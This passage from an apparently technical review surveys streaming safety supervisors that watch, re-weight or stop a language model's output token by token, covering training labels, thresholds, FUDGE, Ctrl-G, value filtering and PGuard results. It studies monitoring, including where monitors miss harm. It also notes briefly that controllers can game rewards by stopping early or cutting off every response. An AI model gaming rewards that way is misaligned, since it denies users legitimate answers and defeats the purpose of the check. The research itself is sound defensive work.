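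A supervisor that re-weights tokens needs this kind of forecast, but it is a poor basis for stopping the text, because a user shouldn't lose a harmless answer just because similar openings often led to harmful ones. The forecast may also be wrong about what this generator would write next if other models or people wrote the training texts.

A segment label marks whether the passage just finished is harmful in its context. *PGuard* keeps each training text whole, with several labelled segments, and applies the loss only at selected positions near the end of each segment, so the supervisor does not have to judge half a sentence. Labelling segments takes less work than labelling every token, but it is still a lot of work. The text training set has about 229,000 samples, of which 157,000 are Alibaba's own annotated data. Training on segment labels does not require the score to stay high after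 a harmful passage, so the software has to act when the score first crosses the threshold.

The third method labels every position according to whether harm has begun yet. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) gets these labels from a teacher, an existing safety model that judges every token. The supervisor is a set of small adapters on the generator's upper layers. It has no recurrent state, but it can read the vectors the generator stored for earlier tokens. The software can stop a response that the supervisor flags.

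The researchers ran the teacher only on responses already labelled unsafe. They marked the start of harm at the first two consecutive tokens that the teacher labelled unsafe or controversial. They then sampled 128 positions from each response, labelling those before that point 0 and those after it 1. To keep these labels from outweighing the classification of the whole response, they gave the sampled positions together the same weight as the final token.

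This teaches the supervisor to remember that something has happened, which suits a recurrent state. But the supervisor also learns the teacher's mistakes. The teacher found a starting point in only 88.4% of the unsafe training responses. In the rest, about one in nine, the researchers labelled all the sampled positions 0 and only the final token unsafe, so the supervisor was trained to flag those responses only at the end.

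Wei and colleagues do without a teacher by using the supervisor's own earlier scores. In the first pass through the training data they copy the final label to every token. In later passes they look at where the supervisor's score rose during the previous pass, and treat each rise as evidence that harm began there. Suppose the scores for five tokens of a harmful response were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. After the first token the score rose by 0.8 in total, and three quarters of that came at the fourth token. The running shares of the rise are 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.875 and 1. The new target blends these with the original label:

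$$\text{target}_t = \beta + (1 - \beta) \times \text{share of the rise so far}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the targets are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1. The researchers lower $\beta$ during training, so the targets depend less and less on the copied label. They also penalize drops in the score from one token to the next.

This takes little compute and needs no extra annotation, but it is somewhat circular. After the first pass the supervisor has learned to forecast harm, so its score may rise when a harmful ending becomes predictable, which can be well before anything harmful appears. Later passes would reinforce that early rise. Wei and colleagues prove that their targets are the best compromise between the original label and the estimated starting point, but their proof does not show that the estimate is correct.

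### Training on one label per conversation

Cunningham and colleagues had labels only for whole exchanges (a prompt and its response), and they adapted the loss instead of the labels. Their supervisor is a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. It computes a raw score at each token, where positive means harmful, and during training it averages the scores of the last 16 tokens. If fifteen of those scores are −2 and one is +8, the average is −1.375, which corresponds to a risk of 20%. The score of +8 alone would correspond to a risk above 99.9%.

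The loss then gives most weight to the positions where the averaged score $\bar{z}_t$ is highest:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t \times \text{cross-entropy}(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t / \tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar{z}_k / \tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label for the whole exchange, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. The researchers set $\tau$ to 1, so if the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets 98.7% of the weight.

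- If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.17, compared with 2.07 if all positions counted equally. The supervisor pays almost nothing for having called the opening harmless.
- If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 2.10, compared with 0.74 under equal weights. One confident false alarm costs a great deal, as it should when a single flag ends the response.

Cunningham and colleagues explain their choice of loss with an example of two exchanges that share a harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the supervisor's risk estimate for the opening to 50%. With their loss, the supervisor can rate the opening as harmless and raise its estimate only when evidence of harm appears.

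The loss doesn't reward the supervisor for flagging harm early, because once the supervisor is confident at any one position in a harmful exchange, the other positions hardly count. Training against the highest score so far would match how a stopping supervisor works, but it adjusts the network through only one position at a time, which can make training difficult. The weighted loss did better in the researchers' comparison.

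When the system runs, it uses a moving average instead of the 16-token window, so it stores one number for each conversation rather than the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try the moving average in training because the window already worked well and was easy to implement.

A moving average that gives each new score a weight of 11.8% gives tokens the same average age as a 16-token window. But if the scores suddenly jump to a new level, the window reaches that level after 16 tokens, while the moving average covers only about 86% of the distance. This difference is probably minor because the researchers also used a moving average in their evaluation, so their results already include its effect.

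### Learning by reinforcement

A supervisor that can only stop the text can learn from labels to recognize bad text. One that alters the generator must also learn which of many possible changes will lead to a better response, and reinforcement learning lets it do so by trial and error. The supervisor tries an action, the frozen generator continues the text, and a program scores the finished response. Training then makes actions that came before good scores more likely. This calculation needs only the scores and the probabilities that the supervisor assigned to its own actions, so the developers don't have to trace errors back through the generator.

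In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small supervisor network to steer Gemma 2 2B in this way. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features, many of which people can interpret. At each token, the supervisor reads the activations at one layer and picks one of about 16,000 features. The software then adds a fixed amount of that feature to the activations.

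The training method, PPO, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. If the critic predicts 0.4 and the response earns a reward of 1, training raises the probability of the chosen features in proportion to the difference, 0.6. If the response earns 0, the difference is −0.4 and training lowers their probability. PPO also limits how far one batch of examples can change the supervisor, so a few lucky responses don't have too much influence.

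For multiple-choice and maths questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For harmful requests, a classifier that recognises refusals set the reward. Cho and colleagues reversed that reward on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so that refusing lowered it. They trained a separate policy for each task, so no single supervisor had to learn the harder skill of deciding when to refuse and when to answer.

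*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Qwen3-4B, as its controller. The controller reads the reasoning so far and the remaining token budget, picks one of seven strategies, such as planning or checking, and writes a short phrase to open the generator's next step. The researchers first trained the controller on existing reasoning traces, in which another model had labelled the strategy behind each step. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, paired with a 7-billion-parameter generator whose weights stayed fixed.

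The second stage used GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares each attempt's reward with the average. The controller and generator attempted each question eight times. If five attempts earn 1 and three earn 0, the average is 0.625. Training raises the probability of everything the controller wrote in the successful attempts, with a weight of 0.375, and lowers it in the failed ones, with a weight of 0.625. It skips the generator's tokens because the controller did not write them. During training the generator always picked its most likely token, so differences between attempts came from the controller.

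The reward covered accuracy and length, not safety. Xia and colleagues point out that if they had only penalised going over budget, the controller could have avoided the penalty by stopping early on questions it had not solved. They therefore also penalised wrong answers that left budget unused. A safety supervisor penalised only for violations would have a similar incentive to cut off every response, so its training must also reward good answers.

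The controller that picks features is a two-layer feedforward network whose only input is the current token's activations. The procedure around it keeps a growing list of features that have been active in the response, which limits what the network can pick, but the network does not learn what goes on the list. The controller in the reasoning study is a transformer more than half the size of the generator it was trained with. Neither controller is a small recurrent network, and whether reinforcement learning could train one to enforce limits is still an open question.

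### When the supervisor changes its own input

The supervisor's interventions change what the generator writes next, which affects training as well as the error rates discussed in the previous section. A supervisor trained on ordinary generated text may have to judge prefixes that the generator would rarely have reached alone. Engineers call this a closed loop because the supervisor's output affects its later input.

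The problem is smaller for a supervisor that only stops text, because the response ends at its first intervention. Even so, its training texts may not resemble what the generator writes. Zibakhsh and colleagues, for example, trained on fixed responses from seven public datasets. *Kelp* (2025), which introduces another supervisor that tracks risk over time, notes that researchers usually test streaming supervisors on static collections of text. Its benchmark instead uses responses written by each protected model. This removes the mismatch, but the supervisor doesn't intervene while the model writes, so its decisions don't affect the rest of the response.

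The mismatch can be serious for supervisors that re-weight or alter. Cho and colleagues trained a supervisor to pick features while the software added a fixed amount of each. When they kept the trained supervisor but varied the amount from token to token, accuracy on maths problems fell from 55.65% to about 41%, because the supervisor had learned to choose features that suited the fixed amount.

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this problem because the supervisor intervenes throughout training. When a supervisor is trained on labels instead, developers need to address the problem by generating text with the supervisor switched on, labeling it, training on it, and repeating.

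At least two studies of re-weighting have used this remedy. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) argues that a value function (a learned estimate of future reward) misjudges unfamiliar text if it has seen only the unguided generator's output. Its method therefore uses each improved value function to guide the generator as it produces text for the next round of training. *MAVIS* (2025) uses a similar cycle and keeps training the same value model on the guided generator's text instead of starting again. Neither *PGuard* nor Wei and colleagues describe repeated training like this for their recurrent supervisors.

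The remedy needs care when the constraint is strict. In the two-token example from the previous section, a text that starts with token a ends well only 10% of the time without supervision, but always ends well with a perfect supervisor. A supervisor retrained on the supervised outcomes would learn to rate a as safe as b and stop steering away from it. It would then block only the bad final token, like the late blocker in that example. One solution is to collect prefixes with the supervisor on, then switch it off and let the generator finish each one several times. The share of good endings would then estimate the original $V$ for the prefixes that arise under supervision.

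### Setting the threshold

After training, a stopping supervisor still needs a threshold, which developers usually set using held-out data (texts not used in training). They have to count false alarms per response, because a supervisor that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000, independently each time, it would stop 39% of harmless 500-token responses. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual figure would be lower, but developers can't calculate it from the per-token error rate alone.

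Zibakhsh and colleagues ran their supervisor on 1,703 safe responses and chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% or 1% of them. The 1% threshold allows only 17 false alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.6%. A threshold for a 0.1% target would have depended on one or two responses.

Zibakhsh and colleagues chose a different threshold for their benchmark scores, the one that gave the highest F1 on validation data from two datasets. On one benchmark outside those two datasets, their supervisor scored 3.2 points below its teacher, a safety model. The threshold was probably a poor fit for that benchmark, since the two models were about equally good at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones.

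A supervisor may also need more than one threshold. *PGuard* has 29 categories of risk and sets a threshold for each, separately for prompts and responses and for text and images. For responses from Qwen3-8B, the GRU variant flags improper financial advice at a score of 0.87 but improper legal advice at 0.10. The raw scores are therefore not comparable between categories, and anyone who retrains the supervisor has to set the thresholds again. The thresholds may also need to change with how often the supervisor reports a score. The *PGuard* benchmark tests used a score every ten tokens, and reporting one at every token with the same thresholds could add flags but not remove any.

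The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers that could refuse on their own to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In a two-stage version, the first classifier only passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, so they set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks and accepted many more false alarms. Even with a large sample of real conversations, the setting is only approximate. One classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat later refused 0.038% of production traffic.

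## Experiments in which a recurrent network re-weights the next token

FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) is the clearest early test of a recurrent network that changes what a transformer writes. In most of its experiments, small LSTMs re-weighted the next-token probabilities of GPT-2 Medium, a frozen generator with a few hundred million parameters. The generator is tiny by current standards and the tasks were poetry, topic and formality, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. They still matter because the study also tested a fine-tuned copy of the same generator.

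### How FUDGE picks a token

Suppose the generator has to complete a rhyming couplet and has written part of the second line. FUDGE chooses the next token in four steps.

1. GPT-2 Medium computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the software keeps the 200 highest.
2. The software appends each of the 200 candidates to the prefix in turn. An LSTM reads each extended prefix and estimates the probability that the finished line will meet the requirement.
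3. The software adds the logarithm of this estimate to the candidate's logit, which has the same effect as multiplying the candidate's probability by the estimate.
4. The softmax converts the results into probabilities, and the software samples from the ten most likely candidates.

This is the ideal re-weighting from the theory section, with the LSTM's estimate in place of $V$. Because the LSTM forecasts the finished line, it can favour a word that only makes room for a later one. In one test, the line had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have made sense after the seventh syllable but would have ended the line too early. The system chose "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

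Yang and Klein built all their predictors on LSTMs, but only some could keep a running memory. The predictors for metre, sentence endings and formality read the prefix from left to right, so the software can in principle save the state and update it once per candidate. The predictors for rhyme and topic also read it backward from the newest token, so the software has to redo that reading for every candidate. These two are therefore not recurrent supervisors in the sense used here.

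### Couplets

The second line of each couplet had to have ten syllables with alternating stress, rhyme with the first line, and end a sentence. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million passages written by GPT-2 Medium. At each step they added the logarithms of all three estimates to the logits. The rhyme and sentence-ending LSTMs also received the number of syllables remaining, so they did not have to count them.

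The test used 154 opening lines, one from the final couplet of each Shakespeare sonnet, and a program checked the completions. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here the original GPT, predicts the text, so lower values usually mean more natural writing.

| System | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium alone | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
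| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |

FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as the fine-tuned model, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). Its text was less predictable, which is unsurprising because GPT-2 rarely writes in rhyme and metre.

The fine-tuned model, however, learned from the same kind of machine-written passages, tagged for metre, rhyme sound and sentence ending, so it had seen almost no correct couplets that met all the requirements together. FUDGE learned each requirement separately and combined them at the end. The result is good evidence that separate predictors are easy to combine, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general, since a developer with a few thousand real couplets could probably have trained a much better model.

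PPLM, the method from *Plug and Play Language Models* that alters the generator's stored vectors, never succeeded. Its metre and rhyme predictors were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspect that this information is hard to extract from the generator's last layer. FUDGE's predictors take the text itself as input. Activations may therefore lack the information a supervisor needs when the constraint concerns the sound or form of words, even though they are often the richer input.

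FUDGE still failed on more than half of the couplets, a failure rate far too high for a safety limit. Yang and Klein note that a system could succeed every time by checking metre and rhyme with a hard rule at each step. They avoided such rules because they wanted a method that also works for properties no program can check.

### Topic and formality

Topic was one of those properties. For each of seven topics, such as politics and space, the generator continued 20 short openings three times each. FUDGE had a list of words for each topic, and its predictor estimated how likely each word was to appear later in the text. The main score was the average number of different words each text used from a second list of related words, which FUDGE did not have. FUDGE scored 0.59, compared with 0.48 for PPLM, 0.28 for the fine-tuned model and 0.22 for the plain generator. In a direct comparison, human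 raters judged 76% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and 24% of the fine-tuned model's, and they also rated FUDGE's texts as slightly more fluent.

A cruder method raised the logits of the listed words without any forecast. It scored only 0.14 and often just repeated the list, which suggests that the forecast helped.

Changing the limit of 200 candidates made little difference on this task, with scores of 0.54 for 100 candidates and 0.61 for 400. Doubling the strength with which FUDGE pushed the generator towards the topic had a larger effect. It raised the score from 0.59 to 0.76 but also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

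In the third task, the generator was a Spanish–English translation model, and an LSTM pushed its output towards formal English. With a generator that Yang and Klein had fine-tuned on the conversations used in the task, re-weighting raised average formality only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, barely changed (22.0 to 22.2). They also fine-tuned a second model for formality and used it to rewrite the finished translations. Formality then reached 0.97, but BLEU fell to 9.6 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. They did not test a translation model fine-tuned for formality.

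These experiments provide little evidence about safety. In every task, the goal was a quality that most of the generator's output lacked, whereas a safety supervisor usually has to keep out something rare, sometimes while a user is trying to get it. The experiments also don't show how much memory contributed. Yang and Klein tried simpler predictors on the first two tasks, and success changed only slightly (to 0.39 on couplets and 0.62 on topics), but those predictors were also LSTMs and so also had memory.

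### A harder test against fine-tuning

FUDGE did less well a year later in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022), where it was a baseline for a new type of generator. The researchers tested FUDGE on five tasks using short restaurant reviews and compared it with GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and matching texts. They trained FUDGE's generator from scratch with the GPT-2 small architecture, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

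The table gives success rates in percent. The fine-tuned model either sampled its tokens or used beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one.

| Requirement | FUDGE | Fine-tuned, sampling | Fine-tuned, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a given fact, such as a five-star rating | 69.9 | 72.5 | 89.9 |
| Follow a given sequence of parts of speech | 27.0 | 89.5 | 93.0 |
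| Match a given grammatical tree | 17.9 | 64.8 | 76.4 |
| Put a given type of phrase at a given position | 54.2 | 26.3 | 54.4 |
| Come within two words of a given length | 46.9 | 98.1 | 100.0 |

FUDGE roughly matched fine-tuning when the text only had to include a fact, and it beat the sampled fine-tuned model at placing a phrase. It did much worse on the other three tasks. In Li and colleagues' explanation of the results for parts of speech and trees, one wrong word in the prefix means the complete text can no longer match the target, so the predictor gives every continuation a low probability. The differences between candidates are then mostly noise and cannot usefully guide the rest of the sentence. The fine-tuned model could continue after the same mistake and get partial credit for the words that matched.

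A safety supervisor could fail in the same way. If a generator has already written a sentence that breaks a rule, a supervisor trained to forecast whether the whole response will be acceptable would rate every continuation as unacceptable, just when it most needs to steer the text away from further harm. One remedy is to forecast only the remaining text. Yang and Klein did this for topic, using a predictor that estimated whether a word would appear in the rest of the text.

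The length score is more surprising, because keeping to a target of 10 to 40 words requires only a counter, which a recurrent network can easily represent. Li and colleagues suggest that the predictor was hard to train because it had to plan ahead implicitly. They describe the predictor's task but not its architecture, so the result is evidence about learned re-weighting in general, not about LSTMs specifically.

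FUDGE compared better with fine-tuning when the researchers combined requirements. When the text had to match both a given fact and a sequence of parts of speech, FUDGE scored 64.5% on the fact and 24.1% on the parts of speech, close to its scores on each task alone. For the fine-tuned approach, Li and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of two fine-tuned models, and the scores fell to 29.4% and 10.5%. When a fact was combined with a tree, both approaches scored 61.7% on the fact, but the fine-tuned pair scored 29.2% on the tree against FUDGE's 15.4%. Together with the couplets, these results suggest that the main strength of a separate supervisor is that developers can add a new rule without retraining for every combination. Fine-tuning seems to be better at learning any one rule, provided there are good examples of it.

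### Exact rules with a hidden Markov model

FUDGE has to learn both what the rule is and how likely the generator is to satisfy it. Ctrl-G, introduced in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), separates these tasks. A finite automaton tracks the rule exactly, and a hidden Markov model predicts what the generator will write.

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between hidden states and emitting one token from each. Zhang and colleagues trained one with 32,768 hidden states to imitate the generator, using 5 million samples of its text in their largest experiment. The model can't observe its hidden state directly, but after each token $x_t$ it can update the probability $b_t(z)$ of being in each state $z$:

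$$b_t(z) \propto p(x_t \mid z) \sum_{z'} p(z \mid z')\, b_{t-1}(z')$$

Ctrl-G is a recurrent supervisor because its list of probabilities $b_t$ has a fixed size and each update needs only the old list and the new token. It reads only tokens, and it computes its state using probability theory rather than learned gates.

Before generation starts, the software works backwards from the end of the text. For every position, hidden state and automaton state, it computes the probability $w_t(z, s)$ that the finished text will satisfy the rule. During generation it looks up the automaton's state $s_t$ after each candidate token and averages over the hidden states:

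$$V \approx \sum_z b_t(z)\, w_t(z, s_t)$$

Suppose a sentence must contain the word "park" and has room for two more words after the next one. To keep the sums short, imagine a model with just two hidden states, "outdoors" and "indoors". It emits "park" 20% of the time outdoors and 1% of the time indoors, and it stays in the same state 90% of the time. Working backwards, the chance that "park" appears in the last two words is 31.4% from the outdoor state and 6.9% from the indoor state. If the candidate "walked" makes the outdoor state 80% likely, its estimate is

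$$0.8 \times 0.314 + 0.2 \times 0.069 \approx 0.265$$

If the outdoor state is only 10% likely after the candidate "typed", the estimate for "typed" is about 0.094. The supervisor therefore multiplies the generator's odds of "walked" over "typed" by 2.8.

The guarantee comes from the automaton. If no continuation within the length limit can satisfy the rule after a token, the estimate for that token is exactly zero and the generator can't produce it. This also prevents the dead ends described in the theory section. The hidden Markov model is a much cruder model of language than the generator, but its errors affect only how natural the text is. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a sentence that had to end in "in the park". A tool that only ruled out impossible tokens attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G produced a sentence about a man and a woman walking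 there.

Zhang and colleagues tested rules that require certain keywords in any grammatical form, specific phrases in a set order, or a word count within a range. Automata can also express "and", "or" and "not", so developers can combine these rules or ban a phrase. They can change the rule without further training.

On CommonGen, a benchmark in which each sentence must use three to five given words, Ctrl-G with GPT-2 Large satisfied the constraint in 100% of cases. FUDGE satisfied it in 47.0%, even though its generator was fine-tuned on the task. Ctrl-G's sentences were also closer to the human-written references.

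A larger experiment used TULU2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter generator, to continue stories or fill gaps in them. The text had to include up to three given phrases, keep to a given length, or both. Ctrl-G satisfied the rules every time. GPT-4, which received the rules as instructions, satisfied them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human raters who didn't know the rules rated GPT-4's continuations slightly higher for quality, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for Ctrl-G's. When success also required a quality score above 3, Ctrl-G's rates dropped to 92% for continuations and 79% for insertions, compared with 56% and 24% for GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably follow such instructions much better, though still without a guarantee.

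This is the strongest evidence so far that a recurrent supervisor can enforce a rule on a transformer, but the rules concerned only which words appeared and how long the text was. Zhang and colleagues mention banning offensive words only as future work. The method would keep listed words out, but the generator could express the same idea in other words, and no known automaton recognises harmful advice. The supervisor was also sizeable in the larger experiment, with about 2 billion parameters to the generator's 7 billion.

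Researchers still use this design, though not always to enforce limits on output. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses the same combination of hidden Markov model and automaton while training a generator by reinforcement learning. The supervisor steers the texts that the generator writes during training and learns from, in order to change the generator's own weights.

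### Filtering by forecast safety

In the most recent work, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) return to learned forecasts and apply them to harmful text. They argue that most re-weighting interferes too much, because it shifts the probabilities even when the response would have been safe anyway. Their supervisor changes the probabilities only when a token's forecast falls below a threshold $c$.

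At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens from the generator and estimates the probability $V$ that the finished response will be safe if it uses each one. It accepts the first candidate with $V \geq c$. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the highest estimate, so a token below the threshold $c$ can still get through.

For example, suppose three candidates have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the threshold is 0.5. If the forecasts for them are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the filter changes nothing, while multiplying by $V$ would shift the probabilities to about 64%, 26% and 10%. If the first forecast is 0.1 instead, the filter removes that candidate and the other two rise to 73% and 27%.

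#### Limiting needless interventions

Einbinder and colleagues call an intervention unnecessary if the generator's own response would have been safe. With an exact $V$, they can bound how often this happens. Suppose the generator answers a certain prompt safely 90% of the time, so the odds of an unsafe response start at 1 to 9. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter acts only if those odds climb above 7 to 3, which is 21 times the starting value. Among responses that turn out safe, the odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, neither rising nor falling on average. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 21 chance of ever multiplying their stake by 21. The filter therefore disturbs at most 4.8% of the safe responses to this prompt. In general, if $p$ is the generator's probability of a safe response, the bound for one prompt is

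$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A learned $V$ does not satisfy this bound, so the researchers set the threshold from data. They run the supervisor on a collection of safe responses and record the lowest forecast in each. To limit unnecessary interventions to 5% with 999 responses, they choose the highest threshold with at most 49 of the recorded values below it. The limit then holds on average for new safe responses, however poor the forecasts are, as long as they come from the same distribution as the collection. In the experiments, the actual rate stayed close to the limit.

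This guarantee protects good text but does not limit how much harmful text gets through. A supervisor with useless forecasts could meet the 5% limit without preventing any harm. If $V$ is exact, the filter also guarantees that the chance of a safe ending never drops below $c$, but with $c = 0.3$, up to 70% of responses could still be unsafe.

#### The value model and its results

The supervisor is a three-layer feedforward network that reads the generator's activations at the current token. Training penalises sharp changes in the score between neighbouring tokens, but the network has no memory of its own when it runs. The researchers did not compare it with a recurrent version, so it is unclear whether memory would have improved the forecasts.

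The experiments used three modest-sized open generators, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three collections of prompts. The table shows the share of harmless responses in one set of tests. Controlled decoding, a competing method, multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

| Prompts | Permitted rate of unnecessary intervention | Generator alone | Value filter | Controlled decoding |
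|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% |

The filter removed roughly half to three quarters of the harmful responses. But it was allowed to alter between 45% and 85% of the safe responses, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of interfering as little as possible. An altered response isn't necessarily worse, and the researchers found that the filter's output stayed closer to the generator's original text than the output of rival methods and was at least as helpful. These figures don't show how much harm the filter would prevent at a limit of 5%.

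The advantage over controlled decoding in this test also deserves some caution. Einbinder and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, the weakest of the values they tried elsewhere, to match the two methods on a theoretical constraint. Since $V$ lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier $e^{0.2V}$ can favour the safest token over the most dangerous one by at most 22%, so controlled decoding was unlikely to change much.

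The test was mainly meant to show how well the filter works when forecasts are bad. The researchers added random noise to $V$, up to twice its usual variation. The share of harmless responses fell to 87.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 89.5% on BeaverTails, but stayed about the same on HH-RLHF, at 94.5%. They interpret this as robustness, which seems fair, but it also suggests that much of the benefit does not depend on precise forecasts for individual tokens.

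A more basic weakness is that the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, both labelled the training responses as safe or unsafe and judged the final results. The supervisor could therefore have learned that model's systematic errors, and the evaluation would not have revealed them. The study also has no fine-tuned baseline, so it does not show whether further safety training of the generator would have reduced harm as much.

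## Experiments in which a supervisor watches and stops the text

Most of the recent supervisors only determine when to stop the text and don't change the generator's probabilities. Experiments with them give the best evidence on whether memory helps, because researchers can run versions with and without memory on the same texts and compare what each version flags.

### The same supervisor with and without memory

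*PGuard* allows this comparison with its stateless, GRU and moving-average variants. The table gives their F1 scores for detecting harmful responses, averaged over eight text benchmarks.

| Generator | Stateless | GRU | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.812 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.819 | 0.857 | 0.839 |

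Both variants with memory scored higher than the stateless one on all four generators, by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points. On the two smaller generators, for which the paper reports each benchmark separately, they scored higher in 30 of 32 comparisons, so the lead doesn't depend on one or two unusual benchmarks. The gap was wider when the prompts contained images. On Qwen3.5-9B, the GRU variant averaged 0.798 on responses and the stateless variant 0.644, though these averages cover only two benchmarks.

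The GRU's lead probably does not come from having more parameters to train. On Qwen3.5-9B, where the lead is largest, the GRU variant's weights take up about half as much memory as the stateless variant's. The moving-average variant is several times larger than either, so size may explain part of its lead.

On Qwen3-8B, the stateless variant read layers 17 to 19, while the other two read layers 19, 20 and 35, so the comparison mixes the effect of memory with the effect of reading different layers. On Qwen3.5-9B, all three variants read the same layers, so that test is cleaner, and memory still gave better results.

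It is much less clear which kind of memory is better. The moving average beat the GRU on seven of the eight benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, but the GRU beat the moving average on seven of the eight with Qwen3.5-9B. The benchmark texts were the same both times, so they can't explain the reversal. It probably reflects differences between the generators or luck in a single training run, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would show which. The GRU was ahead on three of the four generators, which is slight evidence in its favour.

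This mixed ranking supports the claim that a supervisor judges responses better if it carries information forward from earlier tokens. It doesn't show that the supervisor has to learn what to carry, because a set of fixed averages did about as well as a GRU, even though only the GRU can in principle selectively retain a detail such as a patient's name.

Memory helped less with users' prompts. On prompts about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, the stateless variant scored 0.833 with Qwen3.5-9B, the GRU 0.789 and the moving average 0.773. The GRU variant pools the prompt, so only the moving-average variant tests recurrence here. Across the four generators, it beat the stateless variant twice and lost twice. More than half of the moving average's deficit on Qwen3.5-9B came from two of the twelve test sets, which contain exam-style questions about biology and chemistry. Guard models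 differ widely in whether they classify such questions as harmful.

A transformer that can reread the whole text still does slightly better than any of the three variants. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.881 on the same responses, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 0.866. The ranking of the strongest systems also depends on the choice of benchmarks. A third guard model, WildGuard-7B, averaged 0.816, but without the S-Eval benchmark its average rises to 0.871, above the GRU's 0.857 with Qwen3.5-9B.

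*NExT-Guard* (2026) questions whether a streaming supervisor needs any training of its own. It argues that a guard model built to judge finished texts must accumulate evidence in its activations as it reads, so developers can monitor the relevant features token by token. If that worked well, the activations would already contain most of the memory a supervisor needs. In *PGuard*'s tests, however, *NExT-Guard* scored 0.634 on responses, far below the 0.815 of the trained stateless variant on Qwen3-8B. These tests used *PGuard*'s own calibration of *NExT-Guard* because no official settings were available, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to *NExT-Guard*.

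### How early the flags come

*PGuard* also replayed the token-by-token scores of its variants with memory to find where each detected response's score first crossed the threshold. For the unsafe responses the supervisor detected, this happened within the first 10% of the text in 86.3% of cases and within the first 20% in 92.3%.

These figures leave out every unsafe response that the supervisor missed. If it detected 85% of unsafe responses, for example, it flagged about 73% of all unsafe responses within their first tenth. The missed responses may well include many in which the harm comes late or builds up slowly. Early flags are also useful only if the supervisor rarely flags harmless text, since one that flagged everything at the first token would score 100% on this measure. *PGuard* flagged only 2% to 3% of ordinary harmless responses.

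The result weakens the case for long memory, at least on these benchmarks. A supervisor that reaches its verdict in the first tenth of a 500-token response does so within 50 tokens, so it hasn't had to retain information for hundreds of tokens. The advantage of memory in the table therefore probably comes from combining evidence over a few dozen tokens, or from information about the prompt that the state carries into the response. Clearing the state at the start of each response would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

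Results from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, may help explain why the evidence comes so early. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and obtained 41,944 usable pairs of prompt and response. A language model then labelled the responses and classed only 1,535 of them (3.7%) as complying with a malicious request.

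The researchers trained five classifiers on complete responses, then showed them only the first part of each test response, lengthening it in steps of 10%. These classifiers count as stateless here because they reread the whole prefix at every check. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between catching harmful responses and raising false flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.036 on this test set.

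After 30% of the response, the classifiers reached roughly 85% to 95% of their full-response scores, and four of the five had made most of their gain by 10%. The best classifier, a fine-tuned Llama Guard, scored 0.05 from the prompt alone, about 0.78 after 30% of the response and 0.885 after all of it. With the full text, it caught 87.6% of the harmful responses and three quarters of its flags were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1%.
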